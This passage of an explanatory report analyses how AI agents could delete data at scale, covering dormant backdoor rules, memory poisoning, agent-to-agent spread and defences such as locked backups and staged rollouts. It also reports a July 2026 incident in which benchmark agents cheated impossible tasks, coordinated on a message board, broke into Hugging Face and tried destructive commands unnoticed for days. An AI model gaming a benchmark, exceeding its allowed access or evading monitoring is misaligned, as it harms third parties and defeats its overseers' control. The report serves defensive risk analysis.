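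Widespread, lasting destruction then requires six conditions:

- An agent contains the rule.
- The rule survives until someone or something activates it.
- A trigger activates it.
- The agent has the authority to delete.
- Important data lie within that authority.
- Detection and recovery fail to contain the damage.

The rule and the trigger also have to reach many agents, and Matsuoka describes three ways this can happen. A common model or add-on may already contain the rule when companies install it, and a broadcast then triggers the rule. Clean agents may instead pick up the rule later from shared memory, before a broadcast triggers it. Agents may also pass the rule to each other.

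This analysis shows which defences leave a route open. Scanning new models does nothing about rules that agents pick up later, and blocking suspicious emails doesn't stop agents from infecting each other. An operator has to either remove one of the six common conditions or close a combination of routes, such as both broadcasts and messages between agents. Matsuoka considers the authority to delete and the failure of recovery the most reliable places to intervene, because software outside the model can enforce safeguards for both. The shop has already worked on these two with its restricted role and locked backups.

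The evidence covers the parts of the scenario much better than the whole:

| Part | What Matsuoka documents | What remains a supposition |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant rule in a model | Researchers trained models that misbehave only after a trigger | That a widely used model contains a rule to delete data |
| Dormant rule in memory | Controlled attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average in one study | That such a rule has spread through a company's agents |
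| Spread between agents | AgentWorm and Morris-II, both in test environments | Growth of 9% per generation, which follows from invented numbers |
| Malicious add-ons | 157 confirmed among 98,380 public agent skills | That one carries a dormant order for mass deletion |
| Mass deletion across a company | No public case up to 5 August 2026 | The whole scenario |

Matsuoka states that evidence for each part doesn't add up to evidence for the whole. The success rates can't simply be multiplied, because they come from different models and set-ups. The analysis therefore supports the claim that the scenario is technically possible, but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

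It also describes a more elaborate failure than the kind a company needs to worry about first. In the migration example with 200 companies, one misleading line was enough to cause the damage because many agents read it and had permission to drop tables. None of those agents had a dormant rule.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym and had started tens of thousands of them, each supposedly isolated from the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher who later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did.

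Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the benchmark. They looked for ways to cheat and noticed each other through a software repository they all used. On the evening of 8 July, one agent set up a message board, and more than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

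The agents divided up the work. One of them sent roughly 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and the agents that accepted these often delegated parts to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

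The agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark scored them, not to delete data. Hugging Face found that the destructive cloud commands they tried ran only in dry-run mode, as Matsuoka notes. No dormant rule or planted text was involved. The case is good evidence that hundreds of agents can coordinate on a goal no operator gave them, and that the same impossible situation can lead many of them to act this way, but it isn't evidence that they would choose to destroy data.

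The incident counts against part of Anthropic's February argument. The agents communicated in text, and more than two days passed between the first message and the attack, yet nobody stopped them in time. But OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and used its own monitoring, not Anthropic's. The exact counts are also less certain than they look, because the investigators analysed about 1,300 very long transcripts by relying heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

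### When a company's loss becomes a wider one

A wrong deletion can spread beyond one company only if one agent has authority over many companies' data, or if many companies' agents act on the same fault before anyone can warn the others. The loss lasts if the same credentials also reach the backups, or if the victims depend on the same limited capacity to restore their data. The harm outside those companies depends on who needs the data, since a day without an online shop is only an annoyance but a day without prescriptions can injure people.

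Suppose 3,000 shops like the invented one use the same hosting company:

| Arrangement | One bad session | A false line that every agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| Each shop's agent has access only to that shop | One shop loses live data | Up to 3,000 shops lose live data |
| The host's agent can delete any shop's database | Up to 3,000 shops lose live data | Up to 3,000 shops lose live data |
| The host's agent can also delete the backups | Up to 3,000 shops lose data permanently | Up to 3,000 shops lose data permanently |

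Even with good backups, recovery takes much longer when everyone needs it at once. One shop can load its 2 terabytes in 2.8 hours. If the host can read 10 gigabytes of backups a second in total (an invented figure), 3,000 shops need

3,000 × 2,000 GB ÷ 10 GB/s = 600,000 seconds ≈ 7 days.

The host can prevent much of this by releasing changes to its agents in stages. If it gives a new prompt, tool or memory note to 30 shops first and waits a day, a fault that shows up within that day hits 30 shops instead of 3,000, and all 30 could restore their data at full speed. The wait doesn't help against a rule that stays dormant for months, or against a false line that reaches every shop from outside. For those, the host has to limit each agent's authority to one shop and keep the backups out of every agent's reach.
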